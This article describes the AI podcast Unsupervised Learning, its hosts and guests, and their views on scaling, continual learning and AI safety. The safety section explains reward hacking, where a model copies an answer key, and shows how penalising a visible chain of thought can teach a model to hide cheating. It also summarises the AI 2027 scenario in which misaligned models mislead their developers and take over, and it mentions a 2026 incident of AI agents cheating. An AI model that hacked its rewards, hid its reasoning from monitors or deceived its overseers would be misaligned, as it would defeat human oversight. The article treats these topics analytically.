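# Jacob Effron's Unsupervised Learning podcast: interviews with AI researchers and lab leaders

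## Jacob Effron and how his podcast works

*Unsupervised Learning* is a podcast about artificial intelligence from Redpoint Ventures, an American venture capital firm whose investments include Snowflake, Stripe and Mistral. Its main host is Jacob Effron, a managing director at the firm. Since February 2023, he and his colleagues have interviewed people who build AI models or sell products that run on them, and a smaller number who study or criticise the industry. Guests in 2026 included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the industry's main method is a dead end; and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research. The title is a machine learning term for training a model to find patterns in unlabelled data. In its description of *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*, Redpoint promises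 to look at "what's real today" in AI, what is likely to become real later, and the consequences for business.

Effron came to AI through business and healthcare. Redpoint's *Jacob Effron*, the firm's short biography of him, lists a degree in economics and history from Yale and an MBA from Wharton. It then lists jobs at the consultancy McKinsey, at Off Grid Electric, which sold solar power to African households, and in product at Flatiron Health, which makes software for cancer care. According to me.sh's *Jacob Effron*, a page on a profile aggregator, he was at McKinsey from 2013 to 2015, at Off Grid Electric until 2016, and at Flatiron until 2018, where he worked first in business operations and then as a product manager. The page also lists a job at another investment firm, Maverick Ventures, in 2019 and 2020, which Redpoint's biography omits. He joined Redpoint in 2020 to invest in AI,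 business software and healthcare.

Seven of Effron's colleagues at Redpoint announced his promotion to managing director on the firm's website on 8 May 2025. Their notice, *Announcing Jacob Effron’s Promotion to Managing Director* (Raney, Geidt and colleagues, 2025), lists his two podcasts among his achievements. Besides *Unsupervised Learning*, he hosts *Vital Signs*, on health technology, with Nikhil Krishnan. Older pages list him as a partner. Some give both titles, because Redpoint seems to have added a line with the new one to the notes of every old episode, back to 2023.

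### From a partners' podcast to Effron's own

The podcast's two-minute trailer came out on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT, and the first interview followed on 22 February. Effron and Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub who was then at Redpoint, interviewed Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They mainly discussed whether companies should keep their models closed or publish them.

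Effron shared the hosting with four others in the show's first year. The episode notes, reproduced in full in My Podcast Data's directory *Explore every episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*, name them as Warner; Patrick Chase, once a machine learning engineer at LinkedIn; Erica Brescia, a former chief operating officer of GitHub; and Jordan Segall, another Redpoint partner. The five took turns hosting in pairs. Chase and Effron interviewed Matei Zaharia of the data company Databricks, and Segall and Brescia hosted the fourth and seventeenth episodes without Effron. Warner's name disappears from the notes after August 2023. He returned that November as a guest and the founder of the AI company Poolside, for a special episode on OpenAI's brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

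Effron was the most regular host from early on. He hosted several episodes alone in mid-2023, and by that autumn he usually hosted with Chase. In mid-2024, Apple's podcast directory still listed the show as Redpoint's *Unsupervised Learning*, without Effron's name in the title and with four partners as equal hosts. The later description lists Effron as host "alongside" the other three, though he hosts most recent episodes alone. A colleague still joins occasionally. In October 2026, Chase helped interview Erik Bernhardsson of the cloud company Modal, who was on the show for the second time.

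By November 2026, a German directory listed 106 episodes of Redpoint's *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*. The newest, dated 5 November, was numbered 97. Most of the difference comes from the trailer, the bonus episodes and the discussions of AI news, which are unnumbered.

Effron and his colleagues have also written up what they learned from guests in a Substack newsletter, Redpoint's *Unsupervised Learning*. Its posts include *Eight Key Lessons for Rocket-Shipping AI Products* (April 2024) and a survey of AI builders (August 2024).

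### What happens in an episode

Most episodes are a single interview of 45 to 75 minutes. The guest is usually answering a question within about a minute. The conversation then moves from the guest's work to broader questions, such as which methods are reaching their limits, who will make money or what the government should do.

Near the end, the hosts ask a round of short questions, which they called "rapid fire" in the first episode and have mostly called "quickfire" since. The regular question is what in AI is overhyped and what is underhyped, and it had its own entry in the chapter lists by the end of May 2023. The hosts also repeatedly ask what surprised the guest most in building the company, which AI start-ups look exciting, and what the guest would build if they had time. Nearly every guest gets the overhyped/underhyped question, so their answers are easy to set side by side. They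 are less comparable than they look, though, because "overhyped" means overrated relative to what people were saying that month. People were talking about chatbots in early 2023 and, in 2026, about agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

From October 2023 to October 2024, many episodes ended with what the hosts called a debrief, in which two of them discussed the interview after the guest had left. It usually took up the last five or ten minutes, and the investors could say what they thought of the guest's claims. After interviewing Clara Shih of Salesforce, they also used it to discuss two of Redpoint's own investments. The last debrief in the chapter lists follows the October 2024 interview with the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. Since then, listeners have had to pick up Effron's opinions mostly from his questions or from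 the roundups.

These roundups are the main exception to the interview format. In them, Effron argues about recent news with the same two people, Ari Morcos and Rob Toews. Morcos runs Datology AI, a company that improves the data on which models train, and was previously a researcher at Meta and DeepMind. Toews is a partner at another venture firm, Radical Ventures, and writes a column on AI for *Forbes*. He was guest host in June 2023 when Effron interviewed Peter Welinder of OpenAI. Redpoint released the first three roundups in September, October and December 2025. The next was Unsupervised Learning's *AI Vibe Check* in June 2026. The roundups are looser than the interviews and closer to forecasting, since the participants make predictions with dates and revisit them later.

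Logan Bartlett, not Effron, interviewed two of the best-known guests in the archive: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (16 October 2023), and Sam Altman (20 May 2024). The feed now has Effron's name on it, but both episodes are crossovers from *The Logan Bartlett Show*, another Redpoint podcast, whose host is also a managing director at the firm. Effron appears in the Altman episode only after the interview, in a debrief with Chase that starts at 45 minutes. The Amodei episode has no debrief in its chapter list. Amodei is therefore answering Bartlett when he gives his odds of an AI catastrophe or explains why he dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

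### Who comes on

The guest list has changed a good deal. In 2023 the typical guest was the founder of a young company selling a product built with AI, such as Jasper (marketing copy), Tome (slide presentations) or Perplexity (search). Of the 23 numbered episodes that year, 15 featured a founder or chief executive from outside the three big labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only two had a guest who worked at one of the three, according to a count based on LanguaTalk's dated list of titles, *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*. One was Amodei, in Bartlett's crossover episode.

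The count was similar the next year, with two lab employees in 28 numbered episodes. The second, in December 2024, was Noam Brown of OpenAI, who explained o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. Bob McGrew, who had just left as OpenAI's chief research officer, appeared less than two weeks later. In 2025, the number of episodes with lab employees rose to eight out of 29. The number of founders and chief executives from elsewhere fell to 11, including Salman Khan, whose Khan Academy is a non-profit.

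The show's early guests included scientists as well as founders. One was Illia Polosukhin, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2025, four of the eight lab episodes featured people who run products or engineering rather than research, including Olivier Godement, OpenAI's head of product for businesses. The shift toward researchers is clearer in 2026. Five of the nine guests in the main run of interviews from late January to early June were current or former senior researchers at big labs: Jerry Tworek, who had left OpenAI; Pachocki; LeCun, who had left Meta; Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind; and Lukasz Kaiser, another co-author of the transformer paper. Many company builders appeared again in the autumn, though two of them, Yash Patil and Diogo Almeida, had first worked at OpenAI.

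The questions changed along with the guests. Chapter lists from 2023 and 2024 often cover pricing, teaching customers how to use a product, and "hallucinations", which are confident-sounding false statements generated by models. Lists from 2026 include entries such as "RL Beyond Verifiable Tasks" and "Recursive Self-Improvement".

Much of this access depends on product launches. Effron recorded the interview with Brown one day before the full release of o1. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appeared on the day his company released Claude 4, and Vinyals spoke with Effron the day after Google's annual developer conference. Listeners hear from someone who helped build the system while it is still news, but also when that person has most reason to praise it and outsiders have hardly tried it. Tworek and LeCun had left their employers and could speak more freely, though LeCun had his own rival company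 to promote. A few guests have no model to sell, such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical about how well agents work, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

The written notes need some care too, because they are weaker evidence of a guest's exact wording than the recording. In 2023 they were a sentence or two with a list of chapters. By 2026 they often ran to several paragraphs that set out a guest's whole argument, which makes them a convenient guide to what the guest thinks. But they are in the show's own words and are meant to attract listeners, so they often call guests "candid". They also contain errors. Redpoint misspelled the surname of Max Junestrand, head of the legal software company Legora, in the notes to his second appearance, and in one roundup described Morcos as his company's head of research instead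 of its chief executive.

### The training terms the guests use

Readers need some vocabulary to follow the later interviews, and the example of a language model learning to solve algebra problems covers most of it. Its developers begin with *pre-training*, in which the model practises predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Some of that text is algebra, so when given "2x + 6 = 14, therefore x =", the model will tend to continue with 4. At this stage it has learned what solutions usually look like, from muddled ones on web forums as well as good ones in textbooks.

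*Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes afterwards. The developers give the model an equation and let it make, say, eight attempts. If three of them end in x = 4, the correct answer, those three score 1 and the other five score 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the successful three more likely. The process repeats with the next equation. Scoring takes little time or compute because algebra is a *verifiable task*, meaning a program can check the answer. It can put the 4 back into the equation, find that 2 × 4 + 6 is 14, and repeat such checks millions of times. Computer code is also verifiable, since a program can run it and test the result, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable check for an essay on why algebra is worth learning. This largely explains why TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), in its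 summary of an interview with the researcher Sebastian Raschka, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as central to recent progress in mathematics and coding.

Before it answers, the model may write out its working, called a *chain of thought*, such as "subtract 6 from both sides, so 2x = 8; divide by 2, so x = 4." Models solve hard problems more often when they do this, and reinforcement learning makes them do it more because attempts with useful working score better. A model trained this way, such as o1, is called a *reasoning model*. Working longer on a hard equation uses more computing power when the model is run, called *test-time compute*.

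*Alignment* means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. The algebra example shows why a high score isn't enough. The program checks only the final answer, so an attempt scores 1 even if it reaches 4 through two errors that cancel out, or copies the answer from a key it finds in a file on the same computer. Training then makes both kinds of attempt more likely, although the developers wanted a model that can do algebra. They might notice the copying by reading the chain of thought, if the model writes down what it is doing.

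## What guests say about the limits of current AI methods and the arrival of AGI

Effron asks most of the researchers he interviews the same few questions about progress. In spring 2026, he asked Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, four of them in 25 minutes. OpenAI was aiming for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Effron opened with "how are you feeling about those timelines?" He noted that reinforcement learning had worked in code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and asked "what about medicine, law, or finance?" He later asked "what milestones are still meaningful to you?" Finally, he asked what Pachocki thought of the excitement over *continual learning*, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training. The quotations are from The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief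 Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an edited transcript that may differ slightly from the recording.

Effron told Pachocki it was "not totally clear if we've seen true generalization in RL [reinforcement learning] yet", and compared current practice to older machine learning, which tackled one task at a time. Two months later he discussed the same subject with Lukasz Kaiser. He asked both guests how close an AI research intern was.

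### Thinking for longer

Noam Brown of OpenAI discussed o1 with Effron in December 2024, and the first limit they covered, right after the introduction, was the cost of scaling (Unsupervised Learning, *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1*, 2024). Brown said that more pre-training would still produce better models, but that the cost was becoming unmanageable. According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, he put the cost of GPT-2 at about $50,000 and that of GPT-4 at hundreds of millions of dollars for some labs. He said scaling up another tenfold could cost billions or tens of billions, and that at some point nobody would consider the expense worthwhile.

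Test-time compute was far from that point. A ChatGPT answer cost about a cent, and Brown thought people would pay millions of dollars for the solution to an important problem, which is more than 100 million times as much.

The simplest way to spend more computing power on a question is to ask it several times and take a vote. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts is right when three, four or all five of them are right. There are ten ways to pick which three are right and five ways to pick which four, so the probability is

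10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

Taking a majority vote of five attempts uses five times the computing power and raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. Twenty-five attempts would raise it to about 85%. In practice the gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to share the same mistakes. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five lowers accuracy to about 32%. A reliable checker helps far more than a vote because it needs only one correct attempt. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 99%.

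In one long chain of thought, each step can build on the steps before it, whereas the separate attempts in a vote can't use each other's results. A model solving an equation can check its answer by substituting it back in and, if it doesn't fit, look for the mistake. Brown said that OpenAI's researchers saw this around October 2023, when they let a model think for longer and it began to try different strategies, break problems into parts and correct its own errors. Longer reasoning can solve a problem that the model would get wrong on every quick attempt, which voting can't do.

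The result changed Brown's mind about AGI. In late 2021 he had told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it was more than a decade away, because nobody had a general method for using more computing power when answering. Models were getting smarter through pre-training but still struggled with noughts and crosses. Sutskever agreed that pre-training alone wouldn't be enough, and was already working on the same problem. Brown had expected a general method to take at least ten years to develop, but it took two or three. He told Effron that none of the remaining research problems would be harder than the ones already solved.

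In 2025 Effron discussed the subject with Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae of Google in an episode Redpoint titled "Scaling Test-time Compute, Reactions to Ilya & AGI". By then, more than one company was developing reasoning models. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI team behind that year's Mathematical Olympiad results said its breakthrough came from letting models think for hours instead of seconds.

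All this makes claims about the limits of AI harder to test, because a model may fail at a task with a dollar's worth of computing power but succeed with a thousand dollars' worth. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown therefore proposed replacing single benchmark scores with curves that plot performance against computing power. But in a lecture summarised in Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, he said that the only definitive test of a very long task may be to run the system for a very long time.

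### Whether a model has to learn after training

Jerry Tworek, who helped build o1 and its successor o3 at OpenAI, was less confident than Brown when he appeared on the show in January 2026, shortly after leaving the company. He didn't dispute that scaling works. He thought pre-training and reinforcement learning both improve a model at whatever its developers train it to do, with almost no ceiling, but he saw problems outside that training. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), an unofficial summary of the interview, reports that he called models "hopeless" once they get stuck. A user can paste in the error message, rephrase the request or offer encouragement, but none of it changes what the model believes. Intelligence, he said, "works at the problem and probes it until it solves it". He now thinks AGI requires continual learning.

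Tworek's complaint is compatible with Brown's account of models that correct themselves. Brown is describing how a reasoning model can catch a mistake in its working, while Tworek is concerned with a model that misunderstands the problem from the start and whose parameters stay fixed however often it fails. Suppose an AI agent spends a day discovering that a company's software breaks every time the clocks change. An engineer who discovered this would still know it next year, but the agent can use it only while it remains in the agent's *context*, the text the model takes as input.

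Pachocki thinks a model's context may be enough for continual learning. He told Effron that he was "a little confused" by the continual learning movement, because he believes the labs have been working on the problem since GPT-3 in 2020. That model was exciting because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. He says pre-training gives a model this ability, and reinforcement learning teaches it to learn this way more efficiently. A model that could use a year of its own notes as well as a person uses memory would be learning continually in every way that matters to its user. Pachocki expects that further ideas will be needed, but that many of the improvements will come simply from scale.

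Pachocki and Tworek agree on the goal but disagree about whether the parameters have to change. Tworek himself said that changing them is difficult because training is fragile. Engineers work hard to keep it from failing, whereas people rarely "crash out and start talking gibberish" after hearing something new. A network that trains on new material can also lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn this way.

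Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, is closer to Pachocki on this point. According to the notes to his May 2026 interview, *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, he argued that a file-like memory system is more practical than writing memories into the parameters of a model that serves huge numbers of people. One advantage is that everyone can share the same parameters while each user's files stay separate. But a file helps only if the model finds it and recognizes its relevance, which is more or less what Tworek doubts will happen.

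The wider field is just as divided. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Sutskever both consider the lack of continual learning a major obstacle, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company had some evidence pointing the other way. A fair test would give a model a long series of related problems on which it fails at first, let it keep all its notes, and check whether it does better on the later problems than a fresh copy. If notes alone produce steady improvement over months, Pachocki's method is already on its way to meeting Tworek's requirement.

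Despite his doubts about current methods, Tworek said on another podcast that AGI will probably arrive by 2029, according to The Decoder. He once expected reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI, but now thinks continual learning and the ability to perceive more than text are also needed. The guests also use the term differently. Pachocki told Effron that OpenAI was "essentially starting to deploy AGI", by which he meant models that transform the economy. Vinyals thinks AGI in some meaningful sense may already be here. Tworek doesn't count a model as AGI if it proves new theorems but gives up at an unfamiliar obstacle.

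### LeCun's alternative to language models

Yann LeCun told Effron in May 2026 that language models are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. According to the episode notes listed by LanguaTalk, he argues that these models cannot plan because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and that they cannot represent the messy physical world. Text leaves out most of what an animal knows about how objects behave. His objection would still apply if continual learning were solved.

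LeCun thinks that training a model to predict video instead of words would give it the wrong task. If a glass is about to fall off a table, nobody can predict where each splinter will land, and a model that has to predict every pixel will waste resources trying. A person only needs to know that the glass will break.

His alternative is JEPA, short for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. An *encoder* *f* turns each observation into a list of numbers that serves as an abstract summary of the scene. If *x* is the current scene and *y* is the scene a moment later, their summaries are *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*). A second network, the *predictor* *g*, takes the current summary and an action *a*, such as pushing the glass, and predicts the next summary. Training reduces the gap between *g*(*f*(*x*), *a*) and *f*(*y*). Because the system compares summaries rather than pictures, the encoder can drop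 details that are impossible to predict and keep the fact that the glass breaks. The encoder could also give every scene the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so designers have to add something to the training that keeps the summaries varied. Once trained, the system can plan by running several possible actions through the predictor and picking the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

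LeCun's claim is too strong. A coding agent that writes "deleting this file will break the build" in its chain of thought, and then leaves the file alone, has predicted a consequence and acted on it. His argument is much stronger for robots and factories, where words capture little of what matters and restoring an old version can't undo a mistake. The notes describe JEPA as essential for systems that operate beyond language. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which is developing this approach, so he has as much at stake in his argument as Pachocki does in his.

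Two other guests partly agree. Vinyals presented world models, which predict how an environment will change, as a bet that sets Google apart, but he wants them alongside Gemini rather than as a replacement. Kaiser said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had made his own research ten times more productive, but he was still unsure whether transformers, which he helped to invent, can generalise from as little data as people do.

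### Answers that nobody can check

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a score, so it needs a supply of tasks that can be scored. Tworek pointed out that a novelist may wait years to learn whether a book was any good, and a founder may wait five to ten years to learn whether the first decisions were wise or lucky. Vinyals contrasted language models with systems that learn board games, which can play against themselves indefinitely and get a clear result from every game.

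In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which tests what AI systems can do, expected models trained on automatically scored tasks to be better at those tasks than at others, such as writing good documentation. Benchmarks consist largely of work that a program can score, so they may overstate how useful a model will be in an ordinary job.

Human ratings can also mislead. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI supplies human evaluations to the big labs, told Effron in late 2025 that trying to rank high on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, was "basically optimizing for clickbait". According to the notes in LanguaTalk, he said one lab's models had got worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone noticing. Chen has a commercial interest in this criticism because his company sells an alternative, but it is a familiar problem that people reward answers that look good.

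Diogo Almeida makes a similar complaint about the whole industry. He worked at OpenAI and now runs Typesafe, whose model Jev returns choices, scores and probabilities for other software to use. Redpoint lists his November 2026 episode with Effron under a title that includes "AI's Reliability Gap". In an interview the month before, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *Typesafe发布Jev* (2026), he argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits only verifiable benchmarks, and that training on human ratings teaches models to say what people like to hear. A business needs to know when a model is unsure so that it can pass the case to a person. Typesafe trains Jev to estimate its own uncertainty, though Almeida admitted that these estimates still need clear improvement. He considers AGI technically achievable if it means automating most economically valuable work. *Jev创始人：“造产品、不造神”*,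 by 龙, quotes him as saying that the industry took the wrong road after it began training on human ratings.

Pachocki gave Effron an optimistic answer about whether current methods will scale. He thinks that tasks with no clear answer and tasks that take a very long time are hard for the same reason. If a mathematics problem needs a year of work, for example, anyone can check the final proof, but nobody can say for certain what a good first day looks like. A model that could judge its partial progress on the proof would have the skill it needs for medicine or law, and pre-training already gives it some sense of what good unfinished work looks like. He reported "very encouraging signs" without giving figures. The weakness in this argument is that checking the final proof can correct bad judgements made along the way, but a lawyer's advice may never get such a check.

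Vinyals also thinks that training on narrow areas such as mathematics and code generalises surprisingly well. Neither he nor Pachocki gave a number that an outsider could check. Skills clearly carry over to some extent, or models trained so heavily on code and mathematics would be of little use for anything else. It is still unclear whether they carry over well enough for work where mistakes are expensive and slow to appear.

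### OpenAI's research intern

Pachocki's September target is the easiest of these claims to check. He told Effron that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. He expected a model in 2026 to carry out a particular idea for improving models, or to run an evaluation in a different way, but not to handle an instruction like "Go solve alignment". OpenAI's staff were already using Codex for most of their coding, which he called a clear signal that they were on track.

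In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March, around the time of the interview, they completed 23%. By OpenAI's own estimate, the success rate doubled in seven months, so Pachocki was right about the direction. But an intern who failed more than half of these tasks would need a good deal of supervision. Pachocki had also said that models able to work alone for a couple of days were not very far away, and a couple of days is several times longer than these tasks take a person.

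OpenAI set the target, decided what counted as an intern and judged the result. Its researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. They may have tried harder tasks as the models improved, which would make the real gain larger than the reported one, or they may have learned to avoid tasks the models fail at.

In OpenAI's November report, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A program can test serving code fairly well, so agents should have done better at it if success depended only on whether the work can be checked. How much an agent must know about a large existing system may matter just as much.

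Effron had also asked what would still impress Pachocki, who said he was looking for an insight that would intrigue him if someone on his team had come up with it. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, he says internal models "like GPT-4.5 Pro" had already produced minor ideas of this kind. He probably said GPT-5.4 Pro, since GPT-4.5 was about a year old by then, the transcript also misspells Effron's surname, and GPT-5.4 is among the models listed in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, which covers a talk by Brown in June 2026.

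### The Riemann hypothesis and the question of innovation

Vinyals's interview has a chapter titled "Can AI Truly Innovate?" He and Effron discussed what a "Move 37" would look like in science. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts first thought it was a mistake but later admired it.

Slides for a Stanford (2026) course on reinforcement learning, apparently Brown's, included a question about how much computing power a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof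 was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

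Effron had asked Pachocki about critics who call language models mere pattern matchers, unable to produce anything new. The proof refutes that complaint, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. It also counts against the idea that models are always "hopeless" at unfamiliar obstacles, though Alpöge may have helped Claude past some of them.

We learn less from the proof about the rest of Vinyals's question. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done without a mathematician's guidance. People had also chosen the problem and known for generations that it was important. Brown said in June that models lack *research taste*, the ability to pick promising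 questions, and a proof of a famous conjecture doesn't test that. A better test would be whether other mathematicians choose to work on a question or concept that a model proposed. The proof is also weak evidence about medicine or law, because Lean could check every step, and reinforcement learning was always expected to do best at that kind of work.

It also doesn't refute LeCun, whose case rests on the physical world. A better test of his position is his forecast to Effron that the industry would recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027. Strong evidence for him would be a leading lab moving most of its training budget to systems that predict abstract states, as JEPA does, or such a system clearly beating language-based ones at planning in unfamiliar physical settings and rivals beginning to copy it. A few more world-model start-ups would be weak evidence. Google's combination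 of world models with Gemini is ambiguous, since LeCun could cite the world models and Vinyals could cite the language model still used alongside them. If the labs' main models in the spring of 2027 are still language models improved by reinforcement learning, as they are in December 2026, the forecast will have failed. His argument about robots could still be right, because the forecast was about what the industry would believe by that date.

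## What guests say about AI safety and loss of control

Many of Effron's interviews with AI researchers cover safety for a few minutes, and some don't cover it at all. The May 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen about their forecast *AI 2027* and the September 2026 interview with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research are almost entirely about safety.

The table roughly measures how much time episodes spend on safety, regulation or catastrophe. It uses the chapter times that Redpoint publishes to add up the lengths of chapters whose titles suggest those topics. The chapter lists come from My Podcast Data for 2023 and 2024, Apple's podcast directory for April to June 2026, and a German podcast directory for September 2026.

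| Guest | Date | Minutes on safety | Length in minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (with Logan Bartlett) | October 2023 | 30 | 109 | 27% |
| Arthur Mensch | March 2024 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Sam Altman (with Logan Bartlett) | May 2024 | 6 | 54 | 12% |
| Jakub Pachocki | April 2026 | 10 | 59 | 17% |
| Yann LeCun | May 2026 | 17 | 82 | 21% |
| Sebastian Mallaby on Demis Hassabis | June 2026 | 5 | 56 | 10% |
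| Buck Shlegeris | September 2026 | 58 | 58 | 100% |

Apart from Shlegeris, Amodei has the largest share in the table, and Effron didn't conduct that interview. No chapter title mentions safety in the Tworek, Vinyals or Kaiser interviews, or in the four episodes after Shlegeris's.

Chapter titles are only a rough guide, because guests also bring the subject up elsewhere. Pachocki warned about concentrated power in the quickfire round, which the table leaves out. According to the notes in the German directory, Yash Patil of Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses, told Effron in October 2026 that models "reward hack" like water. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, as the model in the algebra example does when it copies from an answer key. The notes mention reward hacking only in passing, but some safety researchers think it could lead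 to an AI takeover.

### The chain of events in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, risking millions of dollars in equity, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He and Larsen published *AI 2027* with three co-authors in April 2025 and defended it on many programmes that spring. The day after Effron's episode came out, *The New York Times* published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under a headline about "total A.I. domination".

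The authors tell the story month by month. A leading American lab builds agents that are good at coding and puts them to work on AI research, so each generation of models helps build the next faster. China steals one of the lab's best models. The theft narrows the American lead, and neither side now wants to slow down. Meanwhile, training has given the newest models goals that differ from what their developers intended, and the models are doing research, including much of the safety research, too quickly for people to follow. Then the lab's staff find evidence that their best model is misleading them.

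The story has two endings. In one, the lab presses on because China is close behind, and the AI systems eventually take over and kill almost everyone. In the other, the lab slows down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, though a small committee holds most of the power.

A story with many steps can be less likely than it feels. If five steps each have an 80% chance and all five are necessary, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But some of these steps aren't necessary. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast, that the theft was "quite plausible" because industrial espionage of this kind happens all the time, but even without the theft, a lab could feel the same pressure from an American competitor. The argument depends on the claims that AI will speed up AI research enormously and that developers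 won't be able to tell what values they have trained into a model.

### Pachocki on reading a model's reasoning

Pachocki is working on the second of those problems. He told Effron that when OpenAI built its first reasoning models, its researchers realised that nobody was directly training the chain of thought. Developers do train a chatbot's answers to be polite and helpful, so the model might leave a motive out of its answer, either to avoid seeming unkind or to conceal the motive. They score the reasoning only by the result it leads to, which gives the model less incentive to make the reasoning look good.

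He compared this with *mechanistic interpretability*, in which researchers study the activity inside a network. Developers haven't trained that activity to look good to an inspector either, but it consists of numbers, while a chain of thought is usually in English. He also expects chain-of-thought monitoring to keep up with more capable models, since a model that works alone for days will write down far more reasoning for people to check.

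In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model because showing it to users would eventually have forced the company to train it to be helpful and harmless, like everything else it ships. He later thought of a second reason, that competitors could have used the visible reasoning to train their own models. He thinks both reasons are valid, but hiding the chain of thought means outsiders can't check the full evidence and have to rely on summaries, which he called "a bit of a stopgap".

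Monitoring a model's chain of thought has a weakness even if no one trains the chain of thought directly. Suppose a model writes that it will copy the answer, and its developers penalise the attempt after reading this. Training then makes the model more likely to solve the problem honestly, but also more likely to copy without writing it down. Developers can avoid this by using the chain of thought only to investigate, but then they need another way to correct what they find. Pachocki said monitoring wasn't a complete solution to alignment "by a long shot".

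Pachocki thinks the long-term problem is generalisation. Developers can mostly control how a model behaves in situations like the ones it trained on. But a much smarter model, or one in an entirely new situation, will do things nobody trained it for, and he asked "what values does it fall back on?" OpenAI is investing heavily in research on how much those values depend on the pre-training data.

Effron asked whether Pachocki's concerns about alignment had "increased or decreased" over the past six months. Pachocki was much more confident than before that research could lead to an extremely positive outcome, but he also expected highly capable models sooner. He said the industry had to be ready to make trade-offs and "possibly slow down development", depending on what it observed.

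Pachocki's comment about slowing down was perhaps the most important thing he said in the hour, but Effron didn't follow up on it. Effron said it was interesting to see safety work across the major labs, asked whether their collaboration had "emerged organically", and then said "I want to shift gears to the inner workings of OpenAI." He had pressed Pachocki more on the AI research intern, asking "How do you know when you've reached that milestone?" when Pachocki said OpenAI was on track. The same question about slowing down would have been at least as useful, because a promise to slow down if necessary means little until a lab says what would make it necessary.

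### Shlegeris and the road from cheating to takeover

Shlegeris came on the podcast after Redwood had helped independently investigate a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face. Effron spent about six minutes of the interview on why AI systems had cheated and more than eight on what might have changed if people had done the scoring.

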